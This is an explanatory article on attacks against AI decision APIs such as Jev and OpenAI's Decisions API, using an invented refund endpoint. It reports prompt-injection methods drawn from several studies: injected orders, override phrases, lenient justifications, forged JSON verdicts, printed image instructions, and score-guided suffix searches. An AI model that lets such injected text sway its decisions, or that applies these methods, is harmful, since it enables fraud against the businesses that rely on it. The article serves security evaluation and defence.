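# Securing AI decision APIs: prompt injection, control of rule updates and signed training data

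## What an AI decision API is and how its answers can be changed

A decision API lets a program send content to an AI model and get back one of a fixed set of answers, usually with a probability for each possible answer. The content may be an email, an insurance claim, a résumé or a photograph of a damaged parcel. Depending on the answer, the calling program files the email, pays the claim or moves the applicant to the next round, often without human review.

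Anyone who can change the answer can therefore change what the program does. An attacker can change the answer by adding something to the content, altering the rules that turn content into an action, or tampering with the records later used to retrain the model.

### LLM judges and typed decision models

The older way to build a decision API is to prompt a large language model (LLM), a general text-generating model, to grade or classify content, a setup called an LLM judge. *OpenAI lancia Decisions API* (2026) explains that the model replies in free text by default, which a program cannot safely act on, so the developer has to ask for a label, interpret the reply and check it against the expected format. Vendors now do part of this work. For example, OpenAI's structured outputs feature makes a model's reply follow a schema the developer has written in JSON, a common text format for data.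 A schema can restrict the reply to "approve", "reject" or "review".

Probabilities are harder to get from an LLM judge. In *Same Attack, Different Judge*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared several kinds of judge under attack. They reached their five LLM judges through a service that did not return the probabilities with which the models generate words, so they asked each model to write a probability into its answer. They treat this self-reported number as weaker evidence of confidence.

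A typed decision model returns a probability for each answer the developer has defined and writes no text. TypeSafe AI, founded by the former OpenAI researcher Diogo Almeida with Erik Gafni and Sasha Sheng, released one called Jev in early access on 14 September 2026. In *Introducing System One Models and Jev*, Almeida (2026) presents it as the first "System One model". Kumari (2026) explains in *What is Jev?* that the name comes from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's term for fast, intuitive judgment. Jev produces all its answers in a single pass, whereas an LLM generates its reply one token (a word or part of one) at a time. TypeSafe charges $0.042 per million input tokens and nothing for output.

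OpenAI followed within weeks, showing its Decisions API as a limited preview at its developer conference on 29 September, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、判断処理に特化した「Decisions API」を一般提供 GPT-6 Lunaを基盤に高速化* (2026). OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) dates the beta to 6 October and general availability to 22 October, both on the model GPT-6 Luna. Perplexity and Cloudflare also sell decision models.

Luna is unusual in this family because it is a general model that also writes text through OpenAI's other interfaces. RBC-Ukraine, relaying a TechCrunch report, says that OpenAI reconfigured it for speed and did not build a specially calibrated model. The Decisions API looks like a typed decision model to the calling program, but the underlying model is different from Jev, so a test of Jev may not predict how Luna behaves.

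### From request to action

A request contains a state and one or more questions. The state is the content and facts submitted for judgment, and an outsider may have written part of it. Jev accepts the state as a plain string, a JSON object or a series of chat turns; the Decisions API takes text, images and JSON. The developer sets the possible answers to each question in advance, and the two products offer much the same three types of answer.

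| Question | Jev's name | OpenAI's name | What comes back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this true? | Noul | predicate | The probability of "yes" |
| Which of these options? | Choice (2 to 255 options) | choice | The options' probabilities and a confidence |
| Where on this scale? | Score (2 to 10 levels) | score | An average of the levels, weighted by their probabilities |

A score can fall between two levels. If a model puts 0.3 on level 2 and 0.7 on level 3, the result is 2.7.

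*OpenAI lancia Decisions API* gives the example of a customer who writes that a shop has charged twice for an order. The developer has asked the model which department should handle the message. The model assigns the billing department a probability of 0.95 and returns a confidence of 0.93. The developer's own program then routes the message automatically if the result is above some threshold, and can hand it to a person if it is below.

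Probability and confidence are not the same number, and the difference matters for security because thresholds often apply to confidence. For a Choice among n options, where p_max is the largest probability any option received, Li and colleagues give Jev's formula as

confidence = (n × p_max − 1) / (n − 1)

When all options are equally likely, p_max is 1/n and the confidence is 0. When one option takes all the probability, the confidence is 1. The formula thus measures how far the leading option has moved from an even split towards certainty. It takes no account of how the rest of the probability is spread: with three options, 0.80, 0.20 and 0 give the same confidence as 0.80, 0.10 and 0.10. (Applied to the billing message, it gives 0.925 for three departments and 0.933 for four. Both are close to the reported 0.93, although one example cannot establish that OpenAI uses the same calculation.)

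A program can use more than a single threshold to turn numbers into actions. TypeSafe publishes a recipe for screening the messages that users send to a chatbot, which Li and colleagues reproduced. It has four yes/no questions, about jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safety limits), harmful requests, medical advice and self-harm, plus a severity score. If the probability for any of the four is 0.35 or more, the program sends the message to review. At 0.70 or more, it blocks the message or, for self-harm, passes it to a support path. If the severity score is 2 or more, the program blocks messages it would otherwise send to review.

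Those numbers are part of the rules, not the model. The rules are everything the operator sets to turn content into an action: the questions, the names and definitions of the options, any policy text, the thresholds and the routing.

### The refund endpoint, an invented example

The examples from here on use an invented shop and invented figures. The shop's website sends every refund claim, 100,000 a month, to an address called the refund endpoint. The state holds the customer's message, any photographs and the order record. The only question is a choice with the options "approve", "reject" and "review". The shop's program pays a claim automatically when "approve" is the top answer with a confidence of at least 0.70, by Jev's formula, and sends every other claim to a member of staff. A rule that sends any decision below a set confidence to a human is called a confidence gate.

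With three options, "approve" needs a probability of 0.80 to pass the 0.70 confidence gate, because (3p − 1)/2 = 0.70 when p = 0.80. If "approve" gets 0.78, the confidence is 0.67 and the claim goes to staff. At 0.86, the confidence is 0.79 and the shop pays.

The same gate would require 0.85 with two options and 0.73 with ten, so a developer who adds an option to the list loosens the gate without changing the threshold.

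Suppose a dishonest claim, judged on its facts, gets 0.55 for "approve", 0.30 for "reject" and 0.15 for "review". To trigger the payment, the customer has to raise the probability of "approve" by 0.25. No other part of the system has to fail, and the resulting answer looks like any other.

### Why a permitted answer can be the wrong answer

Almeida's announcement says that Jev "can't hallucinate" and never makes type errors, meaning that it never returns an answer of the wrong form. Taken literally, both statements are about the form of an answer. Restricting the form has some security value, because a typed decision model cannot write text and so an attacker cannot get it to produce a link, a command or a different bank account. But "approve" is an available answer for every claim, including fraudulent ones, and the format does not help the model choose the answer that fits the facts.

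Independent testing shows that well-formed answers can be wrong even when nobody is attacking the API. Li and colleagues gave Jev 100 phishing emails from a public collection and asked whether each was phishing or legitimate. Jev detected 62 and labelled the other 38 "legitimate" in perfectly formed answers. Three open-weight GLM models, working as LLM judges on the same emails, caught between 77% and 81%. With 100 emails, the margin of error on Jev's figure is roughly ten percentage points either way, so the exact rate is uncertain, but Jev clearly makes many well-formed mistakes.

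Jev also wrongly flagged 27% of 100 harmless requests, compared with 9% to 17% for the LLM judges. These requests were written to resemble harmful ones, so ordinary traffic would probably trigger fewer false alarms.

TypeSafe's more interesting claim is about calibration. A model is calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the answers to which it assigns a probability of 0.80 turn out to be right, and Almeida says that Jev's training aims for this. Even if the claim is true, a refund that only just clears the gate at 0.80 has about a one in five chance of being a mistake. Calibration is also an average over a set of cases. An attacker submits a request he has reworked until it scores well, and the model's accuracy on honest requests with the same score doesn't show how likely it is to be right about that one.

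TypeSafe concedes part of this in its documentation, which lists nine known failure modes, including that irrelevant material in the state lowers accuracy and that adversarial content in the state can change the answers. Li and colleagues point out that the documentation gives no measurements for these failures. In their own tests, forged verdicts planted in the state made Jev pass 19% to 29% of the phishing emails it had previously flagged, but the same forgeries bypassed none of its blocks on harmful requests.

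The vendor and the independent testers both report that Jev is faster than LLMs, but they differ on how much. Almeida says it responds in 70 to 500 milliseconds, 40 to 200 times faster than LLMs of similar ability. Li and colleagues measured 0.7 seconds for Jev and 4 to 24 seconds for the LLM judges, a difference of roughly 6 to 34 times. Distance may explain some of the gap, since TypeSafe generally ran its published tests from the American West Coast, where it hosts the service. Almeida also describes Jev as more consistent than LLMs. The testers found that repeated calls with identical input do not always return identical answers.

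There is less public evidence about the Decisions API. OpenAI says it is ten times faster than its ordinary interface, and the company's head of API, Nikunj Handa, told TechCrunch that some tasks now take 100 to 180 milliseconds, down from one to three seconds. Two outside rankings of decision models placed it eighth and fourteenth, according to UA.News' *OpenAI opens Decisions API to all customers*. Li and colleagues did not include it among the eight systems they attacked. Almeida, who sells a competing product, advises companies to distrust standard benchmarks and test models on their own workflows, RBC-Ukraine reports. That seems the right advice for judging resistance to attack, given how much Jev's results varied from one task to another.

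### Content, rules and retraining data

The three paths for changing a decision differ in who can normally write to them and in how many decisions one successful write can affect. They compare as follows at the refund endpoint.

| Path | Who can normally write to it | Decisions that one successful write affects |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Any customer who files a claim | That one claim |
| Rules | Staff and programs that hold an admin token | Every claim after the change, about 3,300 a day, until someone reverses it |
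| Retraining data | Staff who label records, suppliers of data, and customers whose old claims the shop reuses | Any later claim that fits what the model wrongly learned, until someone replaces the model |

Content is the path that has to stay open, because a refund endpoint is useless if it can't accept text from customers. The typical attack through this path is prompt injection, in which someone places text in the content to steer the model's answer. A customer who falsely reports a broken vase gives the model bad evidence about the vase, just as they would give a human clerk. Prompt injection instead tries to manipulate how the model judges the claim, for example by adding a passage disguised as the result of an earlier fraud check. The distinction can blur, and the model can't reliably tell the two kinds of text apart, because both arrive in the same input and the content is supposed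 to influence the answer.

Li and colleagues assume an attacker who can write part of the state, such as an email, a web page or a document, but cannot change the wording of the questions, the criteria or the thresholds. The attacker can often read them, though. TypeSafe's screening recipe is public, so anyone attacking a company that copied it already knows the questions. The attacker may also want something other than a "yes". One goal Li and colleagues describe is to push harmless cases into review until the human reviewers have too little attention left for the cases that matter.

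The table's figure of one claim per injection applies only if each claim has its own text. If the shop also puts a supplier's product description into the state, one edit by the supplier can affect every claim about that product. Such designs are common enough that OpenAI offers a discount for input that many requests share. One state can also be used for many questions, up to 400 per request in the Decisions API, so a planted passage is present for all of them. It does not necessarily change every answer. When Li and colleagues targeted one of Jev's questions, the other answers shifted by only 0.01 to 0.04.

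Outsiders normally can't change the rules, because doing so requires an admin token, which is separate from the credential that only permits requests for decisions. An intruder who gets an admin token doesn't need to deceive the model. He can lower the threshold from 0.70, and the shop will start paying claims it used to send to staff, even though the model's probabilities haven't changed. A developer can also accidentally give outsiders some control by pasting a customer's words into the text of a question, which Li and colleagues assume only the developer writes.

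The retraining path exists only where the shop or its vendor trains the model further on new records. OpenAI plans to add specialised training to its decision product, according to RBC-Ukraine. Adding or altering records so that the retrained model misbehaves is called poisoning, and its effects appear only after the next training run, perhaps months later. Outsiders can sometimes do this too. If the shop trains on past claims and their outcomes, a customer's text can affect the decision on that claim when it comes in, and later decisions once the model has been retrained on it.

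## Text hidden in the content being judged

A customer who wants to change a decision at the refund endpoint normally controls only the claim. Researchers have tried injecting dozens of texts into this kind of input. The texts differ mainly in what the attacker hopes the model will do: follow an order, accept an excuse, treat a forged record as real, or overlook the important part among irrelevant words.

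### Orders, excuses, forgeries and padding

An order is a sentence that tells the model which answer to give or to ignore the question. Attackers first used orders against text-writing models, which process the developer's instructions and an outsider's text as one stream and sometimes follow the outsider's instructions. Some job applicants also hide orders in their résumés.

In a justification, the attacker leaves the content unchanged and adds a reason to judge it leniently, for example that the sender is a researcher, that the message is fiction or that an email is only a training example. The added text doesn't include an order.

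Jev and the Decisions API accept JSON, so an attacker can try to add a forged field that resembles the output of an earlier check. At the refund endpoint, this might be a false record that a fraud check had already cleared the claim.

Attackers can use padding, which surrounds the relevant part of the content with harmless text. TypeSafe warns that irrelevant material lowers Jev's accuracy, which gives attackers a reason to try it.

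Real injections often mix these. A note saying that someone has verified an answer and that it deserves the higher rating is both a forged verdict and an order. Some attacks contain no instruction, only an argument or a false claim, and others append odd strings of words that raise a judge's scores.

### What orders do to Jev

In *Decision Hijacking*, Wu and Lim (2026) tested orders against Jev 1.13.0 with cases from InjecAgent, a public benchmark for AI agents that use software tools. In each case, a user asks the agent for something, the agent calls a tool, and the tool's result contains an attacker's request for a different and harmful action. They used the part of the benchmark that pairs 30 attacker goals with 17 user tasks, which makes 510 cases.

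InjecAgent's agents write text, so Wu and Lim turned the step just after an agent reads the attacker's passage into a choice for Jev. The state had separate fields for the user's request, the actions taken so far and the latest tool result. The attacker could write in only one slot of the tool result. Jev could finish the user's task, call the same tool again or take the attacker's action. Without an attack, it chose the safe action in all 510 cases.

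With the benchmark's original attack text, Jev chose the attacker's action in 9 of the 510 cases, or 1.8%. The mean probability of that action rose by 0.043. Offering eight options instead of three made little difference (8 cases and a rise of 0.038). Each choice was a single step, and some of the harmful actions would have needed further steps to do any damage.

InjecAgent also has a stronger version of each attack, which opens with an instruction to ignore earlier instructions. This opening makes attacks more effective against some text-writing agents, but it weakened the attack against Jev. No case succeeded, and the mean probability of the attacker's action rose by only 0.009.

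A second experiment tested the parts of the phrase separately. Marking the request as important lowered the attacker's probability by 0.006 compared with the plain request, while telling the model to ignore its previous instructions lowered it by 0.032. Rewriting the request in conversational language also lowered it by 0.006, although Wu and Lim had expected no loss. They do not claim to know how Jev handles the override phrase internally, but a filter that looks for such phrases would catch the weakest attacks in this set and miss the better ones.

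In a third experiment, a label introduced the attacker's passage as material related to the user's task. Wu and Lim had decided beforehand that a change below 0.02 would not matter in practice. The stronger label beat a neutral one by 0.003, and the weaker label did slightly worse than the neutral one. The stronger label beat the weaker one for all 30 attacker goals, so the effect is probably real but tiny.

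Under the plain request, the probability of Jev's safe action fell by 0.084 on average, while that of the attacker's action rose by 0.043. The rest went to repeating the tool call. An injection can therefore spoil a decision without producing the one the attacker wanted. At the refund endpoint, some of the probability might shift to "review".

### How far a probability has to move

Whether a shift of 0.043 matters depends on the margin, which is the probability of the correct answer minus that of the answer the attacker wants. Moving an amount d from the correct answer to the attacker's lowers the first probability by d and raises the second by d, so the margin narrows by 2d. The leading answer changes once d is more than half the margin.

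Take two dishonest claims that the shop ought to reject. In each, an injection moves 0.043 from "reject" to "approve".

| Claim | Reject | Approve | Review | Leading answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin 0.07, before | 0.480 | 0.410 | 0.110 | Reject |
| Margin 0.07, after | 0.437 | 0.453 | 0.110 | Approve |
| Margin 0.50, before | 0.700 | 0.200 | 0.100 | Reject |
| Margin 0.50, after | 0.657 | 0.243 | 0.100 | Reject |

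The second claim would need a shift of more than 0.25.

The first customer still does not get paid. With three options, a probability of 0.453 gives a confidence of 0.18, well below the shop's gate of 0.70, so the claim goes to staff. To trigger the payment, he has to raise the probability of "approve" from 0.41 to 0.80, a shift of 0.39. If the shop acted on the leading answer alone, a shift of just over 0.035 would have been enough.

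An average is also a poor guide to any one case. In Wu and Lim's third experiment, the attack succeeded only when the goal was a request to dispatch emergency services. For most other goals, the probabilities shifted but the choice stayed the same.

Their fourth experiment gave the attacker a score-guided search, in which a program tries many variants of a text and keeps those that move the returned probabilities in the attacker's favor. For each case, the program tried 24 variants, drawn from 72 combinations of openings, endings and numbers of repetitions, and kept a variant only if it raised the probability of the attacker's desired answer by at least 0.01. The mean of the best probability found rose from 0.043 to 0.084.

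Because a single lucky call can look like a success, Wu and Lim sent each final text to Jev five more times and counted a success only if at least three calls chose the attacker's action. By that standard, successes rose from 9 to 18 of 510, or 3.5%. Eight proposals had already produced 17 of the 18. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 0% to 10%, because the successes cluster in a few goals and tasks. Only 5 of the 2,550 final calls chose the attacker's action with a confidence of 0.70 or more, and all five came from one case.

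Two features went with success: a small margin, and an attacker who had written most of the tool result.

| Margin before the search | Attacker's text inside a longer tool result | Attacker's text is most of the tool result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 or less | 12 of 12 succeeded | 1 of 1 |
| More than 0.1 | 1 of 468 | 4 of 29 |

The 12 out of 12 result is less impressive than it looks because Wu and Lim measured this margin with the original attack text already in the state, and in most cases Jev was choosing the attacker's action before the search began. All twelve cases also involved the emergency-services goal.

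The four successes at the bottom right are more worrying for a refund endpoint. Their margins ran from 0.12 to 0.47, and Jev had not chosen the attacker's action in any call before the search. The attacker's words made up 85% to 91% of the characters in the tool result, and the search raised the probability of the attacker's action by as much as 0.38. Wu and Lim call this analysis exploratory, and all four cases share one user task. But a customer's message may well make up most of the model's input about a claim, unless the shop adds a substantial order record.

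### The same injections against other judges

Li and colleagues tested the same injected texts on Jev, on two GPT and three GLM models acting as LLM judges, and on Llama Guard 3 and Prompt Guard 2, two classifiers that Meta trained for filtering. The four tasks were moderating harmful requests, detecting injected instructions in tool results, choosing between the user's task and an attacker's action, and detecting phishing. For moderation and phishing, the researchers took the malicious cases that a system flagged without an attack. The attack success rate is the share of these that the system let through when attacked. Jev flagged 79 harmful requests and 62 phishing emails without an attack.

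Some judges change their answers even without an attack, so Li and colleagues first sent each clean case two more times. The LLM judges changed 5% to 9% of their moderation decisions and 2% to 5% of their phishing decisions. Jev changed 1% of its moderation decisions and none of its phishing decisions. An attack success rate of 5% therefore means little for a judge that changes 8% of its decisions without an attack, but it would be a real effect for Jev.

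Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, sent 50 comparisons twice to the newer Jev 1.14. Jev made the same choice both times in every comparison, but its probabilities moved by 0.014 on average and by 0.07 at most. The decision on a claim with a margin of 0.07 could plausibly flip between runs without any attack.

On moderation, orders reversed at most 1% of Jev's blocks and had only a small effect on the LLM judges. This task may be unusually hard to attack with orders, because one of the questions in TypeSafe's recipe is whether the message tries to override the assistant's instructions. An order is therefore itself evidence for a block.

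Some justifications worked much more often than others. Claims to be a researcher or a novelist reversed at most 6% of any judge's blocks. A sentence that recast a harmful request as a question about why people do such things reversed 56% of GPT-6 Astra's blocks, 54% of GPT-5.6 Sol's, 15% to 28% of the GLM judges', and 9% of Jev's. Some of these reversals may be correct, since the judge was now assessing a question about motives. Li and colleagues did not record what the assistant behind the judge would have written.

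They also tested the sentence in parts. Asking only for an explanation worked at least as well as the full sentence on the LLM judges. Neither that request nor the stated purpose worked alone on Jev, although the request lowered Jev's mean severity score from 2.53 to 2.23, close to the threshold of 2.0.

#### Forged fields

The tasks differed most clearly in how well forgeries worked. All eight forged fields and verdicts failed on harmful requests, and two of them raised Jev's probability of a jailbreak, by 0.15 and 0.10. On phishing, a set of forged moderation fields got 19% of the emails Jev had flagged past it, a forged verdict from an earlier moderation service got 24% past, and the two together got 29% past, or about 18 of 62 emails. If the combined forgery doesn't change the result for the 38 emails Jev already missed, Jev would catch about 44 phishing emails in 100 instead of 62.

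Jev was not the weakest judge in this test. With the combined forgery, GPT-6 Astra passed 33% of the emails it had flagged and GPT-5.6 Sol passed 28%, compared with 8% to 11% for the GLM judges. Against Jev, fields that stated a verdict on the email succeeded more often than fields that claimed an administrator's approval, which succeeded 3% to 5% of the time.

Li and colleagues attribute the contrast to the type of question. In moderation, the judge checks whether the text contains a named hazard. Phishing has no single decisive cue, so the judge has to weigh the sender, links and tone together, and a ready-made verdict can more easily sway the decision. This explanation is plausible, but they acknowledge that it rests on one judgment task. Judging refund claims seems more like detecting phishing than like moderation.

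The attacker in these tests could put a forged field next to the email as a separate JSON field, which a refund customer may not be able to do. If the shop's program puts the customer's whole message into one string, any text he writes to look like a field stays inside that string. The attack is fully realistic when the state includes structured output from a supplier or another outside system.

#### A specialised classifier

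A company can't assume that a model trained for filtering is safer than a general one. One added sentence, which said that the email was a training example, made Llama Guard 3 miss 62% of the phishing it had caught, the highest rate in the comparison. The same sentence had no effect on Jev and got past the LLM judges 0% to 28% of the time. Llama Guard 3 never changed its phishing answers on repeated inputs, so chance doesn't explain the result. When Prompt Guard 2 was looking for injected instructions, the sentence raised its detection rate from 66% to 100%.

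#### Padding and routing

Padding harmful requests with 1,000 to 16,000 tokens of harmless text got 0% to 5% of the blocked requests through, but the test is inconclusive. Li and colleagues meant to compare requests near Jev's threshold with requests far from it, and later found that their "near" group was farther from the threshold than their "far" group. Padding may still work on borderline requests.

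The routing task used InjecAgent cases again, and its results agree with Wu and Lim's. No system chose the attacker's action more than 1% of the time, but Jev's mean probability for that action rose by 0.064, while the largest rise for any LLM judge was 0.015. Counting only changed decisions would not have shown this difference.

#### Repeated attempts and the confidence gate

Li and colleagues also ran a score-guided search on the 50 blocked requests closest to each system's threshold. The program added phrases one at a time from a pool of nine, with at most eight queries per request. It got 5 of the 50 past Jev and 11 of the 50 past GPT-6 Astra, a difference that chance could explain. Most of the phrases came from attacks that had already worked on LLM judges, a choice that favoured Jev.

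Hiding the probabilities did not clearly help. When the program could see only the final action, it succeeded on 4 requests against Jev and 14 against GPT-6 Astra. The successful searches against Jev did need more queries, a median of six instead of four. The clearest difference was in time and money. The full search took about 200 seconds and cost about five cents against Jev, and it took about 1,600 seconds against GPT-6 Astra.

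The confidence gate did well in its only test. The question about motives loosened 19 of Jev's 79 moderation decisions. Of these, 12 fell from "block" to "review" and 7 reached "pass". All seven passes had a severity confidence below 0.70, so a gate would have sent them to a person. The phishing task has no severity score, so this result doesn't show whether a gate would have stopped the forgeries that worked there.

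### Much higher rates in DecisionRobust

Lan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DecisionRobust*, tested the same version of Jev and found that injected text changed its decision far more often. They used four templates: a direct order, a request to check that the answer matches a named one, an order presented as a bracketed note, and a repetition of the wanted answer. They added each template to the end of either the content or the developer's question.

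With the attacker's text in the content, at least one of the four templates changed Jev's answer in 46.3% of the decisions it had got right, and in 41.9% at least one changed it to the answer the attacker had named. With the text in the developer's question, the figures were 32.7% and 30.5%. If success in either place counts, they rise to 54.4% and 49.6%.

The rates varied widely between tasks. Across all templates and both places, Jev changed 96.7% of its choices on a tool-selection task and 12.5% on a task of picking a skill for an agent. On film reviews, it changed 2% of its answers when it chose from a list of options and 57% when it answered yes or no.

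Lan and colleagues then assembled a smaller test set of 374 injections, favouring those that had fooled several of six models, one of which was Jev. On this set, Jev's accuracy fell from 98.1% to 8.3%. The accuracy of OpenAI's Decisions API, which was not used in the selection, fell from 85.3% to 57.2%. The comparison is unfair to Jev because most of the attacks in the set were chosen partly because they fooled it. But the result shows that injections made without reference to OpenAI's product can also work against it.

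Attackers can also put instructions in images. On a separate set of 223 images with instructions printed on them, the Decisions API's accuracy fell from 86.5% to 56.5%. An image injection can succeed simply by covering the evidence, so the researchers kept only images from which two other models could still read the correct answer. Since the refund endpoint accepts photographs, a customer could place a card with injected instructions next to the broken vase.

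The benchmark also includes edits that contain no instruction, such as changed letters and swapped words. These edits altered 69.7% of Jev's correct decisions. The figure drops to 36.6% after removing edits for which two other models no longer gave the original answer, which suggests that many of the apparently successful edits had changed the meaning of the text. The most effective method needed an average of 5,756 queries per case.

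### Why the measured rates differ

Subramanian tested an attack that adds a note to the worse of two answers, claiming that someone has verified the answer and that it deserves the better rating. The attack reversed 23.3% of Jev 1.14's correct verdicts, even though the question given to every model included an instruction to ignore claims about grading.

| Study | Injected text | Correct decisions under attack | Share that went the attacker's way |
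|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and Lim | A request for another action, in a tool result | 510 tool choices | 1.8% |
| Li and colleagues | A forged verdict or set of fields beside an email | 62 flagged phishing emails | 19% to 29% |
| Subramanian | A note claiming verification | Comparisons of two answers | 23.3% |
| Lan and colleagues, each template alone | A prompt for a named wrong answer, at the end of the content | Mixed tasks | 10.5% to 30.1% |
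| Lan and colleagues, any of four | The same | The same | 41.9% |

The 41.9% success rate is about 23 times the 1.8% rate. A factor of two comes from how successes are counted. A single template from DecisionRobust succeeded 20.4% of the time on average, while the 41.9% figure counts an attack as successful if any of the four templates worked. The 20.4% figure is the right measure for a customer with one attempt, and the 41.9% figure is right for a customer who can file four claims and needs only one to succeed.

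Where the injected text is placed explains none of this gap, because the 41.9% comes from text in the content alone. Placement does matter for the headline figure of 54.4%, which includes injections in the developer's question, where an outsider normally has no access. Li and colleagues moved one of their own injections into the question and it never succeeded against Jev, but it had barely worked in the content either.

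Denominators also explain little of the difference in rates, since all four studies count only decisions the model got right without an attack. The studies differ in the direction of the errors they count. Li and colleagues count malicious cases that the model misses, while DecisionRobust's figure of 41.9% covers changes to a wrong answer chosen in advance. For harmless content, that answer can be "unsafe".

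Lan and colleagues measured the 41.9% before selecting any attacks, so it does not come from picking ones that worked. Case selection distorts only their later figures, such as the fall to 8.3%.

That leaves a factor of about eleven between 20.4% and 1.8%, most likely because the injected text differs. Wu and Lim's attacker asks an agent to do something else, in words written for models that generate text, whereas the DecisionRobust templates name one of the available answers. The tool-selection results support this explanation. The two studies' tasks are similar, but the rates are 1.8% in Wu and Lim and 96.7% in DecisionRobust, although the second figure counts four templates in two places. The position within the state may also contribute, since Wu and Lim kept the user's request in a separate field, well apart from the attacker's words. Nobody has run the DecisionRobust templates on Wu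 and Lim's 510 cases, which would show how much each difference matters.

Results for Jev are also a poor guide to how another product will behave. The note that reversed 23.3% of Jev's verdicts reversed between 0% and 49% across the 14 decision models Subramanian tested, 0.4% to 2.3% for four large LLM judges, and 77.3% for a small text-writing model. One of the large models, Claude Haiku 5.5, was more accurate with the note (88.1%) than without it (74.6%), perhaps because it treated the note as a sign that something was wrong with the answer.

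The single-attempt rates on judgment tasks are the closest guide for the refund endpoint. On that basis, hidden text would change Jev's leading answer on roughly 10% to 30% of the claims it would otherwise have judged correctly. The shop's gate at 0.70 would send some of those claims to staff, but none of the three studies behind that range reports how many.

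## Attacks that use the returned scores

Most of the rates so far are for attackers who write a text, submit it and wait for the result. An attacker who can read the model's probabilities can do better, because each query shows whether the last change helped, even when the decision stays the same.

### What a probability gives away

The customer whose dishonest refund claim got 0.55 for "approve" might add a sentence that raises the probability to 0.58. The claim still goes to staff, so the outcome alone would not show him that the sentence helped. If he can see the probability, he can keep the sentence and try another. Eight more gains of 0.03 would bring the claim to 0.82, past the shop's gate. Real gains rarely add up so neatly, but a program can test thousands of changes and keep the ones that help.

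The shop has no reason to show its customers these scores, but anyone can open an account with the same vendor, write a question that resembles the shop's and run the search there. The finished text then has to work on the shop's own question and record, which the attacker has only partly guessed.

In each round of a score-guided search, the program generates variants, queries the model with each one and keeps the best. When a variant flips the answer, the program confirms the change with new calls to the model.

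Without the fresh calls, an attacker would mistake chance variation for success. Suppose a text gives the attacker's answer a true average score of 0.45, and single calls vary around it with a standard deviation of 0.035. If the variation follows a normal curve, about 8% of calls will score above 0.50, so a long search will almost certainly produce some false successes. Requiring two of three fresh calls to score above 0.50 cuts the chance of accepting such a text to under 2%.

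### FlipJev: no success with fixed texts, then 58 of 180

*FlipJev* (Liu, Wang and Xiao, 2026) reports both kinds of test on Jev 1.13. The first used common injections from earlier research on text-writing models: plain orders, orders to ignore previous instructions, false corrections, and a forged copy of Jev's own JSON output. Jev's task was to classify emails by whether they mentioned a machine learning course. In 10,240 paired comparisons of clean and injected emails, no injection changed a correct answer. The forged output moved the average probability of the correct answer by no more than 0.004.

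A search program then keeps the 16 best texts found so far, makes 64 new ones each round by changing a few words, and ranks them mainly by the probability Jev gives to "no". It makes larger changes when progress stalls and trims the winning text at the end. Other attacks on Jev use an LLM to write each new attempt, which is slower than Jev. Word edits take almost no time, so Jev's response time limits the search speed, and a search of 2,000 queries on an email takes about two minutes.

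The main experiment used nine public datasets, each with its own yes/no question, such as whether a news item is about sports. From each dataset, Liu and colleagues drew 20 documents to which Jev correctly answered "yes" with a probability of at least 0.80. The search flipped 58 of these 180 documents to "no" (32%, 95% confidence interval 26% to 40%). The successful texts had 5 to 29 tokens. When they queried each of the 58 ten more times, 50 flipped in at least six of those calls.

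These decisions were far from borderline. At 0.80 for "yes" the margin is 0.60, so the search had to lower that probability by more than 0.30 to flip the decision. Wu and Lim's smaller template search achieved an average shift of 0.084. Most successes came after the first 1,000 queries, and the share of flipped documents was still rising when the budget ran out.

A smaller experiment shows how much the scores contributed. On three long emails, with 1,500 queries each, the full search flipped the decision on one and raised the probability of "no" to 0.48 on the other two. A program that ignored the scores and made random edits to the starting text never raised that probability above 0.07. The sample is very small. The random program also couldn't build on its earlier edits, though without scores it couldn't tell which ones to build on.

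Li and colleagues' adaptive search did about as well without scores as with them, but it started from ready-made phrases that often already worked. Scores should matter more when the attacker starts with a text that fails and has to improve it in many small steps.

### What the added text may contain

Changing the facts in a text can easily change the answer. If someone adds a paragraph about football to a text on banking, "yes, this is about sports" may become a reasonable answer. Liu and colleagues therefore left the document intact and allowed only a suffix of at most 32 tokens after it, without words that name the subject of the question. They excluded film reviews from their totals because almost any added opinion can change whether a review is favourable.

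None of the nine reusable suffixes that Liu and colleagues found is an instruction to return an answer. Most look like fragments of a question. Shuffling a suffix's words removed its effect completely, and changing or removing one key word left at most 4% of documents flipped. The researchers conclude that Jev reacts to a particular pattern of words, because an instruction would usually still work after some rewording.

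The suffixes flipped 155 of 264 documents when the developer's question included a warning that the content was untrusted and that Jev should not follow any instructions in it, compared with 122 without the warning. The warning cut the number of flips from 42 to 7 on four of the datasets. It raised the number on the other five, probably because it happened to contain some of the words on which those suffixes depended.

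### One suffix for many documents

An attacker who tailors a suffix to one document must run a new search for every claim. To find a reusable suffix, Liu and colleagues scored each candidate by its average effect on ten training documents. They then added the best suffix for each dataset, unchanged, to documents not used in the search. These universal suffixes flipped the decisions on 114 of 264 documents (43%), while a neutral note of similar form flipped none.

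| Documents | Flipped by a separate search for each | Unseen documents flipped by one suffix |
|---|---|---|
| Short questions | 65% | 57% |
| News items | 30% | 10% |
| Encyclopedia entries | 5% | 63% |
| Community questions and answers | 45% | 33% |
| Patent abstracts | 30% | 67% |
| Abstracts of scientific papers | 40% | 10% |
| Forum posts | 55% | 42% |
| Court decisions | 15% | 57% |
| Full scientific papers | 5% | 50% |

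In four of the nine datasets, the reusable suffix did better than suffixes found by a separate search for each document. However, each search for a reusable suffix could test up to 5,000 candidates on ten documents each, or 50,000 queries. That is 25 times the limit for a search on one document, so the result doesn't show that reusable suffixes are easier to find.

Some suffixes also worked on other questions. One was found using full scientific papers and the question of whether a paper is about computer science. Without further search, it flipped the answer for 90% to 100% of documents in five other datasets, including one where the question was whether a patent is about chemistry or metallurgy. A customer could therefore find a suffix using a question he can query and use it on one he can't.

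That result, however, is for the best of nine suffixes. Across all 72 combinations of a suffix and a new dataset, the average was 18%, and only 11 combinations reached 50%. Each combination was tested on 20 documents. The questions were also more alike than their subjects suggest, because all nine required a yes or a no and the attack always aimed to change a correct "yes" to "no".

Suffixes found using one type of question may not work on another. In the email searches, the winning suffixes flipped the yes/no answer in 31 of 33 confirmation calls, but flipped the answer to a choice question about the same email in only 1 of 33. But when Liu and colleagues searched against choice questions directly on three datasets, the new suffixes flipped the answers for 30% to 83% of unseen documents. The refund endpoint uses a choice question, so an attacker would need to search against that type of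 question directly.

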